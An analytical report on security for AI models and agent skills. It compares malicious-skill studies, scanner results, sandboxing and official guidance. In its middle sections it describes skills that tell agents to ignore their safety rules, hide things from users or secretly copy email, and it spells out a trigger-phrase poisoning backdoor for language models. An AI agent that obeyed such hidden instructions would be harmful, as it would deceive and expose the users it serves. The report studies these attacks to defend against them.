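A malware scanner looks for known malicious files, suspicious web addresses or telltale patterns in code. Janus and Simpson give the example of a skill that slips an affiliate link into every recommendation so that its author earns a commission. The instruction is ordinary English and contains no malware, and whether it is harmful depends on what the user thinks the skill is for. Code scanners also have little to inspect in many skills. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) found that 88.5% of 31,132 skills had no scripts.

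In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 98,380 skills from two registries, ran 4,287 suspicious ones in isolated containers with fake credentials as bait, and confirmed 157 as malicious. They counted 632 security problems in those 157 skills, with 532 (84.2%) in SKILL.md and 8.5% in script files.

The 84.2% figure supports Janus and Simpson's case less strongly than it seems to, because SKILL.md can contain commands as well as prose. The most common problem in the study was downloading and running outside code, which a conventional scanner has some chance of recognising. Attacks that worked through instructions, such as telling the agent to ignore its safety rules or hide something from the user, made up 209 of the 632 problems, or 33.1%. That is still enough to make scanning only code a poor way to review skills.

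The sample has weaknesses too. One publisher was behind 54.1% of the 157 malicious skills. The registries removed all 157, which Liu and colleagues take as independent confirmation. But when Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) rechecked the skills in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, they could confirm malicious intent in only 95.

In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested scanners on 703 malicious skills from public sources, 3,214 that they generated to cover a wider range of attacks, and 27 from the scanners' own test files. They also ran the scanners on 4,000 popular skills that they assumed were harmless.

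| Scanner | How it works | Caught, of all 3,944 malicious | Caught, of the 703 public ones | False alarms, of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Many malware engines | 21.6% | 87.9% | 4 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Fixed rules | 28.7% | 77.2% | 82 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 74.0% | 620 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Rules and language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 1,465 |

VirusTotal did well on the public skills because 86.6% of them delivered conventional malware, usually by telling the agent to install a fake prerequisite. Guo and colleagues found many of these skills through public reports, so the files may already have been in the malware engines' databases. Only 12 of the 703 skills tried to take control of the agent's goals, identity or rules. Janus and Simpson are right about the blind spot, but few of the attackers caught so far have needed to exploit it. A registry that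 ran only a malware scanner would stop much of today's abuse but be poorly prepared for subtler malicious skills.

Language models can read the instructions, but they raise many false alarms because harmless skills also install software and request passwords. Yang and colleagues' best detector missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 malicious skills among 66,157 on ClawHub in April, or about 0.95%. At those rates, a registry checking 10,000 new skills would catch about 88 of 95 malicious ones and wrongly flag about 620. Human reviewers could check that many if the registry pays for them. One detector that ClawHub uses advised against installing 45.8% of its skills, a warning so common that users can hardly act on it.

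Existing checks let malicious skills through. *MalSkills* (2026) found 262 previously undisclosed ones in three registries that claimed to have security checks, including ClawHub. By July, only 23 of the 627 from April were still identifiable in ClawHub's records. Registries can evidently remove malicious skills, but people may install them before that happens, which is why Janus and Simpson want the review to come first.

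### How much would a sandbox stop?

Janus and Simpson consider sandboxing one of the stronger controls because it doesn't depend on the skill author's honesty. A skill that tells the agent to read the user's keys will fail if the agent can't open the folder that holds them. But they add that a skill can stay within its permissions and still manipulate the agent. The affiliate link is an example, since it only requires the agent to write an answer.

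Of the 157 skills in Liu and colleagues' data, 110 downloaded and ran outside code without trying to override the agent's instructions. The researchers call these "Data Thieves". Another 16, the "Agent Hijackers", tried to override the instructions without downloading and running outside code, while 8 did both and 23 did neither. Liu and colleagues did not test sandboxing as a defence, but a sandbox with tight limits on files and network access should stop most of the thieves and would be much less effective against the hijackers. As a rough estimate from these numbers, it would prevent a majority of the attacks, though one publisher made over half the skills and so strongly affects that proportion.

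Janus and Simpson suggest filtering network traffic against the addresses a skill declares, but a malicious author can declare a malicious address, so someone else has to approve the list. Popular sites are also a problem. Guo and colleagues print a skill that sends the agent to GitHub for malware, but many legitimate skills need GitHub.

A malicious skill can steal data without any unusual access. One email skill in Liu and colleagues' collection secretly copied every message to an attacker. Because an email skill must be able to send email, a sandbox that let it work would probably have let the copies out too, unless it also restricted who could receive them.

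## How does the advice compare with official and industry guidance?

Most of these measures come from ordinary software security. Janus and colleagues explained why in the abstract of their 2024 talk, where they called models "essentially code" and argued that attackers can exploit them much like any other software. People should therefore handle models with the same care. HiddenLayer had put it more bluntly in its unsigned summary of the ransomware demonstration, advising companies not to run models internally if they don't know where they came from.

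Models in some formats are literally code. TensorFlow's own security notes call its models programs and warn that they may read files, use the network and start other processes. In 2023 HiddenLayer told Google what SavedModel's file operations could do. Google replied that the problem was not severe enough to track as a security bug and that users should run untrusted models in a sandbox. HiddenLayer objected that many users don't, and that a sandbox may itself hold training data worth stealing.

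Calling a Safetensors file "code" is only an analogy, since the file contains nothing to execute. The analogy is still useful because an attacker can swap or tamper with a file of numbers as easily as with a program.

### What software security contributes

The malicious torchtriton package of December 2022 shows what the borrowed habits are for. A company with a software bill of materials, which lists every component in a product and its version, could have searched for the machines that had the affected PyTorch build. Developers who had pinned each package to a known hash would have got an error message instead of malware. A training job running under its own account, with no SSH keys within reach, would have given the package less to steal. (People who install nightly builds usually want the newest version, so few of them would have pinned anything.)

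Software companies also control their builds. They compile a product from reviewed source code, on a machine that few people can change, and keep a record of what went in. For a model, the nearest thing to a build is the training run. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), from an industry project under the standards body OASIS, works through what this means:

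- Two people review the code that defines the model's structure, because one insider could otherwise add a backdoor.
- The pipeline signs each checkpoint, a saved copy of the half-trained model, and verifies it before training resumes. Otherwise an insider could alter a checkpoint and then force a restart.
- A manifest lists each data source with its version and hash. It also records the mixture, for example 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Someone who changed those percentages could skew the model without touching a single document.

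In 2025, Janus urged teams to build security into each stage of developing and running a machine-learning system, an approach usually called MLSecOps. The talk *Insane in the Supply Chain* (Wickens and Janus, 2024) concentrated on threat modelling, in which a team works out who could interfere at each point in its system, and how.

### Eight measures compared

The main government document comes from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), which revised it on 5 March 2026. The US National Security Agency and agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand and the UK co-signed it. For skills, the closest equivalent is OWASP's *Agentic Skills Top 10* (2026), a draft that ranks ten risks and gives the main control for each.

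| Measure | Janus and co-authors | Australian Cyber Security Centre | Coalition for Secure AI | OWASP (skills only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | Look for code that runs at load time; audit the behaviour of skills too | Malware scans, software tests and model scanners | Automatic scans of dependencies and formats | Scan at publication and again at installation |
| Formats | Avoid deserialization flaws; assess each format separately | Weights that can't execute, fixed graphs, weights-only loading | Ban pickle; use ONNX or SavedModel, among others | Safe parsers, loading in a sandbox |
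| Signing | Sign models and whole skill packages | Hashes, checksums and signatures | Sign models and checkpoints; verify at several stages | Reject unsigned skills; log every registry change |
| Access | Sandboxes for models and skills | Least privilege, separate network segments | Least privilege, two-person code review | Minimal permissions, containers |
| Data checks | Validate training data (a late addition to the 2022 post) | Quarantine, test, clean and trace data | Record sources, hashes and mixture | No entry for training data among the ten risks |
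| Inventories | Not in the 2022 or 2026 post | Bills of materials, register of approved models | Bills of materials, build records | List of all installed skills |
| Incident response | Not in the 2022 or 2026 post | A plan for the AI supply chain | Playbooks for tampered models | Checklist for malicious skills |
| Supplier contracts | Not in the 2022 or 2026 post | Security terms, audit rights, duty to report incidents | Provider assessments, service agreements | Publisher checks, private mirror of approved skills |

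*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a report by the US standards institute NIST, overlaps with some of this advice but mainly classifies attacks. The Australian guidance uses NIST's codes, and puts both malicious serialization and malware hidden in weights under the code for supply-chain attacks. NIST's supply-chain advice is to scan model files and use safe formats such as Safetensors, which is close to what Wickens and colleagues wrote in 2022. The report adds a precaution for training data collected from the web. Many datasets are only lists of web addresses, and somebody who takes over an expired address can change what it returns. If the dataset's publisher also supplies a hash of each item, the person downloading it can detect the change.

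Janus's advice and the official and industry guidance broadly agree on the first four rows of the table. This makes her advice mainstream, but it is weak evidence that the measures work, because the guidance is based on expert judgement rather than tests of the recommended controls. The Australian Cyber Security Centre acknowledges that the effectiveness of security tools "can be hard to verify" and tells readers to assess them before relying on them.

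### Before the purchase and after the break-in

The official guidance goes well beyond Janus in the last three rows of the table, largely because the audiences differ. Janus mostly addresses people who are about to load or publish a file. The Australian guidance also addresses organisations that buy a finished AI system and may never see a model file. These buyers can't scan the file themselves, so they depend on the contract, which can give them the right to audit the supplier, require the supplier to report incidents, and bar it from training on their data. For the same reason, the Atlantic Council (2025) recommends "know your supplier" checks to find out whether every other company in the chain protects its data properly.

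Inventories and incident plans matter once something has gone wrong. If an employee ran the script from the fake Privacy Filter repository, advice on scanning would no longer help much. The company would need to find out which machines downloaded the repository, then replace every password the malware could have read. OWASP's short checklist for a malicious skill is practical here: isolate the affected agents, revoke their credentials, look for signs that the attacker has spread to other systems, and tell the registry.

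An AI bill of materials extends the software list to models. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wants it to name a model's training data sources and known limitations, and wants organisations to require one from suppliers and maintain it. If researchers later find that a public dataset was poisoned, a company can look up which of its models were trained on it. But the list is reliable only if the supplier is honest, and the Coalition for Secure AI warns that attackers may falsify a model's records to hide what they did. It therefore wants trusted build systems to generate tamper-proof records.

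### Disagreements over formats and hidden malware

Janus and her co-authors are more precise about file formats than the Coalition for Secure AI, and are a better guide on this point. The Coalition lists ONNX and SavedModel as alternatives to pickle that work "without the associated security risks". For SavedModel this is wrong, or at best half right, because of the file operations that Janus warned about in her 2024 talk.

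The Australian guidance is worded more carefully but has a similar gap. It recommends "immutable graph formats", but a graph that nobody can alter may still contain an operation that reads a private file. Keras needs the same caution because its check for Lambda layers did not cover older file types, according to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws. A company that banned only pickle would still be exposed to attacks through other model formats.

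The Australian guidance also suggests scanners that look for malware hidden in weights, an approach that disappointed Wickens and colleagues. Another Australian suggestion is more promising, which is to prune, compress or fine-tune the model so that any hidden data falls apart. The ransomware demonstration shows why this could work. It can hide data in the last 3 of the 23 bits that store a weight's fraction. The common 16-bit format known as float16 keeps only 10 fraction bits, so converting the model throws away the last

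23 − 10 = 13 bits,

including all 3 that hold the malware. But the malicious instructions in the pickle would run as soon as somebody loaded the model in order to convert it, so the conversion has to happen in a sandbox. It also invalidates the publisher's signature.

The differences are smaller for skills. Janus and Simpson recommend OWASP's list and its proposed skill format, which would include signed publishers and content hashes. But OWASP's sample signature-checking code reads a single text file, so a registry that copied it unchanged could leave bundled scripts unsigned, contrary to Janus and Simpson's advice. OWASP also tells registries to display install counts beside each skill. That looks unwise given OWASP's own evidence that, at the peak of one campaign, five of the seven most-downloaded skills on ClawHub were malware.

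### Weights can't be reviewed like source code

Nobody can inspect a trained model the way a programmer can read software's source code. Even ResNet18 has about 11 million weights, none of which means anything on its own. A backdoor can be spread across many of them, in a file that passes every check on its code, format and signature.

The Coalition for Secure AI rejects the idea that a model is safe just because a company trained it in-house. An insider with access to storage could change the weights and leave few traces.

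Poisoning can also take surprisingly little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each made up of normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack was unreliable with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

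For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) out of roughly 260 billion:

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

This makes it hard to check training data by sampling it. If an average document has 1,000 tokens, the whole collection has about 260 million documents. A reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250. An automatic filter would do better against gibberish, which is easy to recognise, but an attacker with a subtler aim could write documents that look normal. The experiment has limits. Producing gibberish is fairly harmless, 13 billion parameters is small by current standards, and a real attacker would first have to get the documents into somebody's training data.

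The Australian guidance suggests regular performance tests, but these would reveal a backdoor only if a test happened to include its trigger, which the tester doesn't know. The guidance also suggests training several models on different data and comparing their answers. That could expose a model whose accuracy has dropped, but it too would reveal a backdoor only if a test happened to include the trigger, and not even then if all the datasets shared the poisoned source.

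The Coalition for Secure AI proposes recording which software functions a model normally causes its framework to call, and raising an alarm when the pattern changes. This could catch a model that starts opening a network connection. But a poisoned model that only gives a wrong answer does the same arithmetic as a clean one, with different numbers, so its pattern of calls would look normal.

Reproducible builds are harder to achieve for models than for ordinary software. A user can recompile a program from its source and check that the result matches the published version. The Australian guidance recommends something similar for models, but to do it in full, the user would have to train the model again, and almost no user could afford to do that for a large model. Training on graphics processors also often gives slightly different weights each time, so the hashes might not match even if nobody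 had tampered with the model.

### Does the advice allow for this?

Janus's advice partly matches official and industry guidance. HiddenLayer's *Weaponizing Machine Learning Models with Ransomware*, the current version of the 2022 post, calls for "rigorous validation of training data and models" but doesn't explain how to do it. That sentence was missing from HiddenLayer's text as late as November 2025, so it seems to be a recent addition and is poor evidence of what Wickens, Janus and Bonner advised in 2022. The security evaluation that Janus and colleagues recommended in 2024 and Janus's separate treatment of backdoors in 2025 are better evidence that they looked beyond malicious code.

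In the 2026 post, Janus and Simpson go further. They want auditors to look for skills that are "technically clean but behaviourally compromised", and they tell companies to give skills the same scrutiny as third-party code. Auditing for compromised behaviour works better for skills than it would for models, because a reviewer can at least read a skill's plain-language instructions, but can't find a backdoor by reading a model's weights. Auditors would have to test the model's behaviour instead, and tests can miss a trigger that nobody thought to try.

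Treating every downloaded model as a possibly hostile program is still a good rule for handling files, and a team that follows it will avoid many of the attacks found so far. The team will need other evidence before it trusts the model's answers, mainly about the training data and the people who controlled that data.

### Putting the guidance into practice

The Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (2026) at the University of Oxford largely agrees with the principle. It wants organisations to build on existing security practice and adapt it to AI systems, which consist of many layers and interchangeable parts. It also calls for incentives to behave securely, better basic knowledge inside organisations, and existing guidance to be consolidated into resources people can use in their daily work.

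The Australian guidance has 19 headings for protecting data and models alone, and it leaves each organisation to decide which measures come first. The Coalition for Secure AI tells companies to keep their security records in a "Repository of Artifacts". Its approved text still has an unfilled placeholder where it should direct readers to the coalition's own repository of further material. OWASP's skills list is at version 0.5.

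There is little direct evidence of how organisations use this advice and guidance. Companies still enforce signatures by hand, and many in HiddenLayer's survey couldn't say whether they had suffered an AI breach. This suggests that many lack the basics, including the records needed to investigate an incident.

The Australian guidance hints at which measures a team should take first if it can't take them all. It calls trusted sources "simple yet effective" and says that secure formats rarely have significant downsides, but warns that training several models for comparison may be impractical where the risk is low. The claim about formats is a little optimistic, since PyTorch's weights-only setting rejects some legitimate models. A team that needs one of these would have to convert it in a sandbox or find another model.
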